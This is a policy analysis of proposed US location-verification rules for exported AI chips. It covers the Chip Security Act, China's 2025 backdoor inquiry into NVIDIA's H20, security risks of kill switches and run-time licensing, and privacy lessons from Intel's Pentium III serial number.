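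It is less clear whether the 60 boxed GPUs must be reported. No check has confirmed that they are outside China, so a strict reading would require a report on them too. As Huang told the Senate, servers can stay boxed for months, so Commerce would have to decide how long a "reasonable time" is. With a short period, BIS would receive reports of many ordinary delays, but a longer one would also give smugglers more time before a report is due.

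The June text has no effect on several other things that could happen to these chips:

- If the cloud company rents all 8,000 to a Chinese customer, the location checks still succeed. BIS's separate rule on remote access would have to deal with the rental.
- If BIS learns that the ten missing chips are in China, it can investigate and seek penalties, but it gains no means of switching them off.
- If the company already had older GPUs in the building, the Act does not reach them until someone exports them again or transfers them within Malaysia.

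A violation of the Act would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, with the same penalties. The duties would fall on companies that design and sell chips, not on factories that only make them to another company's design. The duties would not apply to chips inside the United States.

### The limits on Commerce

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing, like the region locking that Brass and Aarne discuss, would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area. The text also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

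This wording stops Commerce from claiming that the law obliges it to require a kill switch. It does not forbid Commerce to use its other powers, which the June text expressly preserves, or prevent a manufacturer from adding a kill switch voluntarily. It is therefore weaker than an explicit ban on kill switches, which is how the CAIS Action Fund describes similar wording in an earlier draft.

Small changes to this clause could matter. The July 2025 draft protected chips from any mechanism that would "undermine" their cybersecurity. By June the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which would give Commerce some room to accept a minor weakness. The July draft also avoided mandating "hardware-based" location checks, which could have been read to include any check that uses the device key in the silicon. The June wording excludes only physical changes, so a firmware update that uses the existing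 key would clearly be allowed.

### Is the technology ready?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill, arguing that its requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. Trade associations had earlier asked for years of further review and for proof that the technology works at global scale before any mandate.

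The CAIS Action Fund replies that companies cannot oppose deployment and then cite its absence as evidence of failure. It also quotes NVIDIA's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop" and points to the prototypes on H100 chips.

Infobae reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had readily agreed in technical discussions that the company could comply. Foster is the only source for this claim. He said the representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

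NVIDIA's later conduct is better evidence. It requires cloud customers abroad to install software that verifies the location of their chips, so it cannot easily claim that such software is unworkable. But the accuracy can still fairly be called "untested", since neither NVIDIA nor the accounts of the H100 prototype give an error rate. The CAIS Action Fund gives the precision as about 50 miles (80 km), near the favorable end of the 10 to 1,000 km range that Brass and Aarne give for such methods.

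These doubts are stronger objections to some versions of the eventual rule than to the Act. Commerce could begin with audits and use delay-based checks where trials show that they work. Audits would also address the trade associations' complaint that many data centers have no outside connection, since inspectors can visit those sites. A rule that relied only on delay-based checks everywhere within a year would deserve the industry's criticism, because that timetable leaves little time for a large trial.

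### Would it help or hurt exports?

Industry groups also expect lost sales. The Information Technology Industry Council has argued that tracking requirements could make US chip companies less competitive, and the Software & Information Industry Association has raised similar concerns. Foreign buyers who dislike American location checks could turn to Chinese suppliers, and every exporter would have to pay for firmware, servers, audits or paperwork. IAPS estimates that the delay-based network itself would be cheap.

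Supporters think the bill would increase sales. Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needs confidence that the chips it exports will not reach the Chinese military, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund sees broad restrictions as the main alternative to the bill and argues that they encourage other countries to turn to Chinese technology. Location checks would make it easier for BIS to approve exports to trustworthy buyers and would reduce the cost of sending inspectors.

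*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a June 2026 press report, describes a letter in which a group of companies backed the bill and strongly disputed that it would reduce American sales abroad. Supporters argued that the bill would allow sales of sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that buyers would pass them on to China.

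The June text does not guarantee that bargain. Commerce must include in its reports any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it does not have to make any or act on them. In November, BIS instead tightened controls by introducing license requirements for Malaysia and Indonesia. Exporters would therefore bear a definite cost with no guarantee of a benefit, unless Commerce used its rule to promise faster licenses for chips that pass.

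The claim about lost sales is also hard to test in advance. Sales depend on whether buyers have a good alternative, and the CAIS Action Fund notes that China cannot yet meet world demand. If that changes, Commerce could use the waiver, but it would have to show that foreign chips were available in sufficient volume to cause a problem. Buyers may care less about the cost of a location check than about whether they believe the mechanism checks only location.

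## China's inquiry into the H20 and the security objections

Chinese officials voiced doubts about US location checks while the Chip Security Act was still a new bill. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA had weakened to meet US export rules and sold mainly to China. NVIDIA denied that its chips had such functions. Neither side published much evidence, but the dispute drew attention to the serious objection that an on-chip control built for one government could give others access to the chip.

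### The summons and the denial

The US government had restricted the H20 that spring, and the Trump administration let NVIDIA resume sales about two weeks before the summons, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain backdoors, deliberately built ways around a product's security.

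Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the CAC's notice in English. The regulator stated that serious security problems had been found in NVIDIA's chips, that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and that US experts considered NVIDIA's location and remote-shutdown technologies "already mature". It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

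NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. The next day the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked for "convincing proof of security" in a commentary, as Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post. On August 5 NVIDIA published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese. In it, the company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and urged US policymakers not to require them.

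A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, which is a trivial amount for NVIDIA. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. The CAC opened one into the US memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and private companies became wary of buying them.

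### What each side could show

The CAC's notice did not identify a flaw in the H20, cite a test or name an affected chip. Two of its three grounds concerned what US lawmakers wanted and what experts thought possible. At the time, the US proposals had not become a rule and nobody had set technical requirements, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025).

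Yuyuantiantan, an account linked to Chinese state media, published the fullest public version of the Chinese case on August 10. *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) argued that a manufacturer could build a shutdown function into the H20's hardware, firmware or the software developers use with it. Such a function could respond to a preset condition, so keeping the chip offline would not necessarily prevent a shutdown. Yuyuantiantan also cited the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, which found that leading AI chips already had many of the features on-chip governance would need.

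All of this may be true even if the H20 has no backdoor. A device key can help prove a chip's location, but a chip with one does not necessarily report its location to anyone. The CNAS report describes what governments and companies could build, and Yuyuantiantan did not report finding any of it in an H20.

NVIDIA also offered little evidence for its denial. It wrote that companies should secure their products through "rigorous internal testing, independent validation" and compliance with global standards, but it did not name an outside laboratory that had examined the H20. The denial is plausible because a secret kill switch would put NVIDIA's worldwide business at risk if someone found it, but a customer who already distrusts the company has little reason to accept that argument.

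No test could give the *People's Daily* complete proof that the H20 has no hidden function. A laboratory can watch a chip's network traffic, read whatever firmware it can decrypt and examine parts of the silicon. Finding a hidden function would prove the accusation, but these checks could miss one with a rare trigger. Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to examine and the government had good reason to publicize a discovery, so the lack of a published finding counts somewhat in NVIDIA's favor.

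Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, was "skeptical" of the claim because the announcement gave so little detail. A reader quoted him in the comments on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

### Chinese purchases after the summons

On August 12, 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging them from using the H20. The notices were firmest about government and national security work, including work by private companies, as one would expect if officials were worried about security.

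Chinese objections to the H20 went beyond security. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese skepticism rose sharply after Trump cabinet members Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, NVIDIA's main Chinese competitor. Yuyuantiantan argued that the H20 had only about 20 percent of the H100's computing power and fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that AMD's chips, which were not the subject of the CAC's notice, also got a cool reception.

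The same mixture of motives appeared in January 2026, after the United States had agreed to let NVIDIA sell the more powerful H200. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities limited imports to "special" or "necessary" uses such as university research. Analysts suggested that the authorities wanted to protect domestic chipmakers, reduce security risks or gain leverage in trade talks. Chinese companies still wanted the chips and had reportedly ordered about two million H200s for 2026, nearly three times NVIDIA's stock of 700,000.

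Sales then shrank, though reports differ on how much. NVIDIA said in August 2026 that its revenue from chips for Chinese data centers was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and that it had stopped selling H200s under license. The reports may differ because the $2.4 billion includes chips for other uses or sales outside mainland China, or because sales recovered after August.

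NVIDIA probably lost some H20 orders because of the inquiry, especially from state customers. Nobody can say how many, because US restrictions, Chinese industrial policy and the quality of the chip also affected sales. It is unclear whether the CAC ever formally closed the inquiry. For US policy, the size of the loss may matter less than the fact that a proposal to track chips gave Beijing a public reason to distrust them long before any law required tracking.

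### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025, during this dispute, news outlets reported that US authorities had put physical trackers in some shipments of AI servers. The Hoover Institution (2025) included one of these reports in a reading list on China. These trackers are different from what the H20 was accused of containing, though the two are easy to confuse. A physical tracker is a separate device, with its own power and radio, that officials place in or with a shipment. It doesn't use the GPU's firmware or device key, and it cannot slow the GPU down or monitor its computations.

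Trackers can also report while a boxed GPU is on a truck, a stage that location checks miss. A tracker stops being useful when somebody finds it or its battery runs out. Authorities have to choose which shipments to track, so trackers are better suited to investigating a suspected smuggler than to checking every exported chip.

The reports are evidence that US authorities were willing to track some hardware in secret, which gives a Chinese customer a reason to be suspicious. They are not evidence that NVIDIA built a tracking function into its chips, but they don't rule it out either. Even if every chip could report its location once switched on, investigators would still need separate trackers to follow boxed servers.

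### How one flaw could reach many customers

The security objection does not depend on anyone at NVIDIA or in the US government acting in bad faith. It runs like this:

1. A mandatory function adds code to the chip or its host computer, and often adds keys as well.
2. Some of that code has privileged access to the machine, and privileged code can have flaws.
3. All the chips of one model share a design, and most run similar firmware.
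4. An attacker who finds one flaw may therefore be able to use it against many customers.

NVIDIA calls such functions "single points of failure". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that US and allied governments, armed forces and companies would use the same chips as the suspected smugglers. It warns that an attacker could learn where sensitive systems are, or disable them.

The third step is hard to dispute. The others depend on what the function does:

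| | Signed reply to a location check | Telemetry agent | Remote shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New code | A short routine in firmware | A program on the host | Firmware that obeys outside commands |
| Key involved | The chip's own device key | A token for the customer's account | A key that authorizes commands |
| What a thief could do with the key | Fake the replies of one chip | Send false reports to that account | Stop any chip that accepts the key |
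| Can the owner remove it? | Only if the firmware permits | Yes | No, if it is to work against the owner |

Signing a reply to a landmark server adds little risk, because recent chips already use the device key for attestation. The main change is that the server's messages reach the code that signs. If that code mishandled a message, an attacker might gain access to the part of the chip that holds the key, and every chip with the same firmware would have the same weakness. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the messages small, which leaves an attacker little to manipulate. The chip needs to accept only a fixed-length random number and return only a signature.

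The Center's worry about revealing locations needs a separate remedy. If a chip replied to anyone, a hostile government could rent servers around a military data center, time the replies and estimate its location. The chip could check that each challenge came from an approved landmark, but that requires another key and more code. It would be simpler for the host computer to block everyone except the landmarks. The owner controls the host, and an honest owner has good reason to keep strangers out.

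A telemetry agent such as the one in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence contains much more code, and a flaw in it could expose the servers that run it. But the code runs on the customer's own computer, where the customer can inspect, update or delete it. The risk is more concentrated in NVIDIA's cloud service, which receives reports from many customers. A thief who broke into it could steal inventories and network addresses without attacking any chips. That would be a serious leak, but it would not by itself stop the GPUs.

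The objection holds in full for a remote shutdown function. The function has to work even when the owner objects, so the owner must not be able to disable it. If a million chips accept commands signed with one key, anyone who steals that key can try to shut them all down. Giving each chip its own key would help only if the issuer did not store the keys together. Requiring signatures from several independent parties, as the FlexHEG proposal does for changes to its rules, would be a better safeguard, but it would not fix a flaw in the code that checks the signatures.

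The damage would depend on what the chips were used for. NVIDIA's statement lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and game consoles among the products that use its GPUs. The danger under the Chip Security Act would be narrower than that list suggests, because the Act covers only data-center chips, but hospitals and utilities can rent those too. The Center warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if the systems that depend on the chips have no safe way to fail.

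NVIDIA can already sign new firmware for its chips, and bad firmware could disable a GPU, so a thief with NVIDIA's signing key would be dangerous even without a government-mandated kill switch. Normally, though, someone who controls the host has to install the firmware. A remote kill switch would remove that requirement, and it would have to work at short notice on chips all over the world.

### The Clipper chip as a precedent

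NVIDIA and the Center both compare on-chip controls to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. A researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw the next year. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center, and political support for it collapsed.

The researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to keep Clipper's encryption while shutting the government out. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as one that let unauthorized people in through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore a better precedent for owners evading a mandatory function than for outsiders exploiting one. It also gave the government access to the content of private calls, while a signed reply to a location check contains none of a customer's data. The comparison is stronger on trust, since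 many potential buyers did not want a chip with a government backdoor.

### What careful design can and cannot settle

Supporters of location checks answer the security objection mainly by proposing to add as little as possible to the chips. The CAIS Action Fund notes that chips already transmit data on temperature and power, and argues that adding a location check to those messages would need little technical change. The Center's complaint that chips would need extra components and consume more power applies to designs like FlexHEG, but hardly to a firmware update that signs an occasional random number. In Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), software experts said that NVIDIA could verify location without weakening its chips' security.

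Chip owners may want the function for themselves. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips between data centers and protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns the chips it checks, so it can change the software when it finds a flaw and does not have to persuade a foreign customer that the checks are harmless.

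To persuade doubtful customers, a manufacturer could publish the code, pay outsiders to attack it and leave out any command that changes how the chip runs. Someone who took over a landmark server could then send false challenges or record false times, but could not order the chip to stop. This safeguard works only if the signing code is sound. Publishing the code also helps only if customers can confirm that their chips run that code and nothing else, and they cannot easily check the silicon. China's government would be unlikely to accept a review by a US laboratory. It might accept one by its own experts, but NVIDIA would then have to show its designs to a government that wants to help its competitors.

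Attestation has a different weakness when the suspect owns the server. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that attackers with physical access can defeat hardware attestation on some current systems. A small signing routine may therefore be safe for a hospital to run but give weak evidence about a smuggler with such access, so the risk to honest customers and the risk of evasion need separate assessments.

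Another problem, the Center warns, is that older chips could keep a vulnerable mechanism for years after the rules or the technology had changed. Manufacturers could let owners switch the function off when support ends, which would be sensible for security, but smugglers could use the same switch. Regulators would do better to promise security updates for as long as the check is compulsory, and to remove the check from chips that no longer need export controls.

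### Licenses that a chip needs in order to run

Representative Bill Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would not give officials a way to disable a smuggled chip. In 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill requiring US regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing those without a proper export license from starting up. The Act includes only the tracking requirement. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its license before connecting.

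This is run-time licensing. Petrie's offline licensing is one version. A typical system would work as follows:

1. An issuer, such as the manufacturer or a government agency, signs a license for one particular chip. The license sets a limit, such as an expiry date or an amount of computation.
2. The owner loads the license onto the chip.
3. The chip checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the license is for this chip and has not run out.
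4. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down unless the owner has loaded a new one.

The descriptions of Foster's plan leave out who would issue the licenses, how long they would last and whether they would apply to chips already in use. If a chip checked its license only at startup, an owner could keep it running indefinitely by never switching it off. A limit that the chip counts down as it works would prevent that.

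A chip keeps running after a missed location check, but it stops if its license is not renewed, whether or not anyone has decided that its owner did something wrong. A chip with a remote kill switch runs until it receives a command to stop, so its owner can block the command by cutting the network connection. Disconnecting a licensed chip does not keep it running, because it still needs a new license when the old one expires.

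Chips that stop working when their licenses expire would help enforcement but could also disrupt honest owners. In a data center with 9,000 GPUs on 90-day licenses that expire evenly over time, about 100 licenses would expire each day. If the issuer's server failed for a week and the owner always renewed at the last moment, 700 GPUs would stop. Renewing 30 days early would prevent this unless the failure lasted more than a month. But a smuggled chip could run for up to 90 days on its last license. Shorter licenses would stop smuggled chips sooner but give honest owners less time to deal with a failure.

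The Center argues that attackers could exploit offline licensing to make US chips useless. To stop honest owners' chips, an attacker would have to block renewals for long enough or find a flaw in the code that checks licenses. Stealing the issuer's signing key would not be enough, because the key would let the thief issue valid licenses, which would help smugglers keep their chips running. A stolen kill-switch key would be more immediately dangerous to customers than a stolen license-signing key.

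The issuer itself could also refuse a renewal, which may be the larger concern for many foreign buyers. A government that can withhold licenses from a smuggler could also withhold them from an entire country during a trade dispute. The CAC could only allege that the H20 had a shutdown function, but the seller of a licensed chip would have to explain the function to every buyer, so no inquiry would be needed.

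Some technology policy experts critical of the Chip Security Act warned in 2025 that a location requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Foster's plan is an example of such controls, though Congress would have to pass a separate law to enact it. Tom's Hardware also judged that stopping unlicensed chips would be much harder than locating them.

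Licensing could also make reporting compulsory in practice. An issuer might require a recent location check, or a record of what the chip has been computing, before renewing a license. If the owner refused, the chip would stop working when its license expired.

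## Intel's processor serial number and the privacy objections

A chip with no backdoor can still reveal more than its owner wants. Intel faced this objection in January 1999, when it announced that the Pentium III, its next processor for personal computers, would have an electronic serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott within hours, and Intel left the number out of its next generation of processors. The number only identified a chip, while reports from an AI chip could also include its location and how heavily it is being used.

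### What the number identified

The serial number had 96 bits, of which 32 gave the type of processor and 64 were unique to the chip. Any program on the PC could read the number with a single instruction. Intel expected companies to use it to keep track of their computers. It also expected online shops to check it alongside a password, so that a thief with the password would still need the customer's PC.

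Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the serial number to a Social Security number that would "follow you through cyberspace", as quoted in the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*. The same page repeats a press report that a Pentium III computer would send out its number automatically when it went online. Intel denied this in a March 1999 document for PC makers, printed in The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000). Intel called the number "passive" because a website had to send a program to the PC to read it. But Dinant (2001) pointed out in *Law and technology convergence in the data protection field* that an ordinary web page could contain such a program, though the browser might first ask whether the user trusted the site.

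The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought the number would also fail as a security measure, because software on the PC could return a false one. In *Intel's Processor ID*, Schneier (1999) compared a website to a shop that can't look at a customer's identity card and has to accept whatever number the customer recites. AI chips avoid this weakness by signing their replies with a device key. But the signature also makes tracking harder to escape, because the chip's owner can't fake the number to protect their privacy, as a Pentium III owner could have.

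Schneier saw one good use for the number, tracing stolen processors. Thieves were hijacking truckloads of them, and a database of stolen numbers would have let buyers check processors before buying them. Intel had said it would not provide such a database. Export officials now want something similar, except that Schneier's version relies on buyers looking up numbers and doesn't collect reports from chips in use. It would not stop buyers who know their chips are smuggled, since they have no reason to check.

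### The off switch

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, Junkbusters and Privacy International organized the boycott four hours after Intel's announcement on January 20, according to Tech Monitor. Intel first promised software for switching the number off, then said the software would switch it off by default. The organizers met with Intel on January 28 and continued the boycott.

The switch worked like this:

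1. When the PC started, programs could read the number unless the BIOS, the built-in program that starts a PC before Windows loads, had blocked it.
2. Windows loaded and ran Intel's utility, which disabled the number.
3. The number stayed off until something reset the processor, usually a restart.

Brian Gladman found a gap between the first two steps and described it in Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK)'s *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*. Any installed program could set itself to run when Windows started and read the number before the utility disabled it. The BIOS could close the gap, but Intel recommended that it leave the number on by default, and Gladman doubted that most owners could change the setting.

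A German computer magazine then claimed that software could activate and read the number without the user's knowledge, Computerworld New Zealand reported. Intel said the magazine had not done this. But in a document for PC makers, Intel conceded that some computers reset the processor when they woke from sleep, which turned the number back on. The utility checked every 15 seconds and would turn the number off again.

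Intel also did not fully control whether the serial number was switched on. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, said in CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) that the decision had always belonged to the PC makers. Some PC makers went further than Intel. IBM said it would disable the number in the BIOS, according to The Independent's *Network*.

The Center for Democracy and Technology and another group asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the Pentium III, Tech Monitor reported. Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation later added their own material, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Pentium III serial number protest gains*. Intel told PC makers that the public reaction was small. The company was getting a hundred or more privacy queries a day, compared with thousands during the uproar over a calculation flaw in the original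 Pentium in 1994.

Intel could let PC owners turn off the serial number because it was meant to benefit them. An export check on an AI chip has to work even when the chip's owner objects, so chipmakers can't offer the same option.

### Foreign governments and the withdrawal

In February 1999 the Article 29 Working Party, made up of the data-protection authorities of the EU countries, recommended that hardware and software should not, by default, collect, store or send lasting information about a user's computer. Its *Recommendation 1/99 on Invisible and Automatic Processing of Personal Data* (1999) addresses the practice in general and does not name the Pentium III. *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* (Leprévost, 1999), a study for the European Parliament, discussed the chip by name and gave Parliament the options of asking the US National Security Agency and the FBI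 what role they had played in creating the number, and of considering legal measures to keep such chips out of European computers. The study offered no evidence that either agency had been involved.

In July 1999, China's information ministry told government agencies to disable the serial number and, even with it disabled, to keep the computers off the internet, according to The Register's *China says no to Pentium III, chip IDs and Win98* (1999). *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), published in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that the order also applied to banks, telecoms, tax offices and the military. Chinese PC makers told the ministry that the most reliable protection was to use Chinese products, and the ministry called for faster work on a Chinese processor. Intel replied that, as far as it knew, it could still sell to the government with the number disabled, Tech Monitor reported.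 The H20 affair 26 years later involved much the same mixture of security and industrial policy, but the Pentium III really had the feature China objected to, and Intel was advertising it.

By October 1999 the protest had gone quiet. An Arizona state senator had proposed banning the chip, but no US state appeared to have done so, according to The Register's *Whatever happened to… Intel's processor serial number?* (1999). In April 2000 an unnamed Intel source told Wired that the next chip, code-named Willamette, would have no serial number because the gains were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us" (McCullagh, 2000, *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*).

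Intel confirmed the decision a week later but denied that privacy groups had forced it. According to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000), the company said that newer technologies were better suited to security and asset tracking. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

Both explanations are probably true. Hardly anyone used the number, so even moderate damage to Intel's reputation outweighed the benefit of keeping it. The precedent is weaker for AI chips because customers already pay for confidential computing, which relies on the chips' device keys. A protest on the scale of 1999 would be less likely to get those keys removed.

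### Four questions about an identifier

Critics and defenders of the serial number often argued past each other because they were answering different questions:

| Question | Pentium III | AI chip that signs reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can others identify the device? | Yes, but software could fake the number | Yes, reliably, while the key stays secret |
| Can they link its records over time? | Yes, if websites stored the number | Yes, if every report carries the same identity |
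| Can they tie the records to a person or company? | Only with other data, such as an account name | Usually, through sales records or a registry |
| Who can compel disclosure? | Authorities with power over whoever stored the records | The same, plus the Commerce Department if the Chip Security Act passes |

Intel mostly answered the first question, stressing that the number identified a processor and was not broadcast automatically. Gladman was more worried that the number could be used to link a person's separate identities. Someone who wrote about politics under a pseudonym and shopped under a real name on the same PC could be identified if both websites read the number. In some countries, that could expose the writer to persecution.

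Linked records can reveal a good deal about a user even without a name. Dinant describes how an advertising company that linked a browser's visits through a cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a PC, could infer the user's country, job position, and employer's size and industry. Unlike a cookie, a serial number built into the processor cannot be deleted.

Gladman also noted that the agencies most likely to want the number were often exempt from the laws that protected it. Switching the number off or outlawing unauthorized access to it would deter an honest software company but would not reliably stop an intelligence service.

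### What a month of records would show

Suppose an AI chip sends this report: chip 4471, March 3, 2028, 14:00 UTC, Malaysia, 96 percent utilization. On its own, the report is of little use to anyone but the chip's owner. But suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 8,000 such chips, and each reports once an hour. Over 30 days, they produce 720 records per chip, or 5.76 million in all. Suppose also that a competitor obtains these records and knows from sales records who owns the chips.

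| Chips | Pattern over the month | What the competitor could infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | Above 90% day and night for 19 days, then idle within the same hour | One customer finished one very large job |
| 2,000 | Busy in the Japanese daytime, quiet at night | A service with users in Japan or Korea |
| 1,000 | Near zero throughout | Unsold, broken or spare capacity |

The large job took 5,000 × 24 × 19 = 2.28 million chip-hours, which made the contract worth about $6.8 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The competitor could offer that customer a lower price the day after the job ended, and could guess that the cloud company was keen to fill 1,000 empty chips. A rival AI developer might be more interested in the size of the job. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total was about 8 × 10²⁴. If the job was a training run, the rival would have early notice of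 a new model. High utilization does not prove that the job was a training run, and customers sometimes pay for chips they leave idle, so all of these are guesses, though good enough to act on in a sales negotiation.

A foreign government could estimate a country's total computing power, and how fast it was growing, by adding up the records of every provider there. If procurement records showed that 500 of the chips belonged to the defense ministry, a sudden week of round-the-clock use of those chips would stand out, even though no record described what they were computing.

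Replacing the chip's identity with a random label would not help much if the label stayed the same. A former tenant that knew when its rented chips had been busy could find the labels with that pattern, then watch how the next tenant used those chips.

If the regulator asked only whether each chip was outside the destinations of concern, and asked only once a month, the cloud company would submit 8,000 answers, all of them yes, instead of 5.76 million records. Those answers would not reveal the large job, the Japanese service or the empty capacity.

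A yes-or-no answer also leaves out some things the regulator might want to know. A chip that had moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission would still produce a yes, and so would one that a Chinese company was renting. The answer protects the owner's privacy only from people who see nothing else. In a delay-based check, the landmark server still measures the reply time and receives the network address, and whoever runs it would have to discard both.

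### Personal data, trade secrets and national secrets

A record can be sensitive for several reasons, each calling for a different safeguard. One reason is that it contains personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person. Dinant argues that data linked to a PC is personal even if several people use the PC, just as license plates and phone numbers are. Records from a data-center chip that serves thousands of people at once reveal very little about any of them, but if a university assigns a GPU to one researcher, its hourly utilization shows when that researcher works.

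The cloud company's empty capacity and its customers' schedules are trade secrets. Data-protection law does little to protect them because it covers information about people. The company needs a rule that punishes officials or contractors for passing the information on. The Chip Security Act's June 2026 text would apply existing export-law confidentiality rules to the information the Commerce Department collects.

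Confidentiality rules don't solve the problem of national secrets. If the US promised to keep the Malaysian defense ministry's records confidential, competitors and China might not get them, but the US government would still have them.

Gladman complained that Intel had made a decision about risk that belonged to PC owners. He did not object to the serial number in principle. Consent is harder in the cloud, where the chips' owner can agree to send reports that mostly describe its customers' work. A provider could at least tell customers what it reports and to whom, as the European authorities asked of software makers in 1999.

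### Today's objections

The sharpest current objection is to reports about what a chip is computing. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, raised it shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the Chip Security Act. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he argued that even alluding to "workload verification methods" would aggravate foreign customers' fears about privacy and security. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking. ITI would prefer that BIS get more money and staff.

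Flynn calls the fears of US allies "unfounded", so his argument is about how the bill would look to buyers. Fears about workload verification would be reasonable, though. If a month of utilization figures can reveal a customer's schedule, a list of the customer's tasks would reveal much more. The June text dropped workload verification, which largely resolves this objection.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raises a similar concern about trust. It notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because they worried the US could control the jets through their software. The comparison is loose, because cost was also a factor in those decisions and a location check gives no control over a chip.

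CSIS's remedy is less private than the location checks it criticizes. It recommends voluntary checks on who uses exported chips, but it wants the law to require cloud providers to monitor high-risk AI workloads. CSIS compares this to the checks banks make on their customers. Such monitoring may well be better enforcement, but providers would have to learn what their customers were doing, which a location check does not require.

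### Limits on what is collected and kept

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it covers only data-center chips and that checking a chip's location requires no user data. This answers most of the 1999 complaint, because households do not own H200s and a location check would not track anyone's web browsing. The cloud company's complaint still stands, because data centers are where the valuable trade secrets are.

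Kit Conklin, who supports the bill, writes in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* that delay-based checks can confirm a chip's location without monitoring what users do. He proposes that an independent third party act as monitor in partnership with BIS and a chip company. But he also expects BIS to watch "millions of data points" a day and wants it to monitor which foreign companies use the chips through the cloud. Checking a million chips once a month each would produce only about 33,000 results a day, so Conklin evidently has a larger or more frequent collection in mind. The privacy of his scheme would depend on what data it collected.

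The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. A company could then keep the measurements and hand over only the result. The June text allows this, but it also lets Commerce verify locations itself and demand information about current users.

Encryption stops anyone on the network from reading a report in transit, but the recipient can still read it. An independent monitor could receive the reports and pass only the failures to BIS, but a government with legal power over the monitor could order it to hand over everything it had.

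Deleting records is therefore a stronger protection than restricting access to them. Hourly reports from 8,000 chips would produce about 70 million records a year, and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence keeps its more frequent reports for a year by default. If the monitor collected one answer a month from each chip and deleted the chip's last passing result when the next one arrived, it would never hold more than about 8,000 records. Investigators would then have no history of reply times to show when a chip had moved, and a chip that left just after passing could be gone for a month before anyone noticed.
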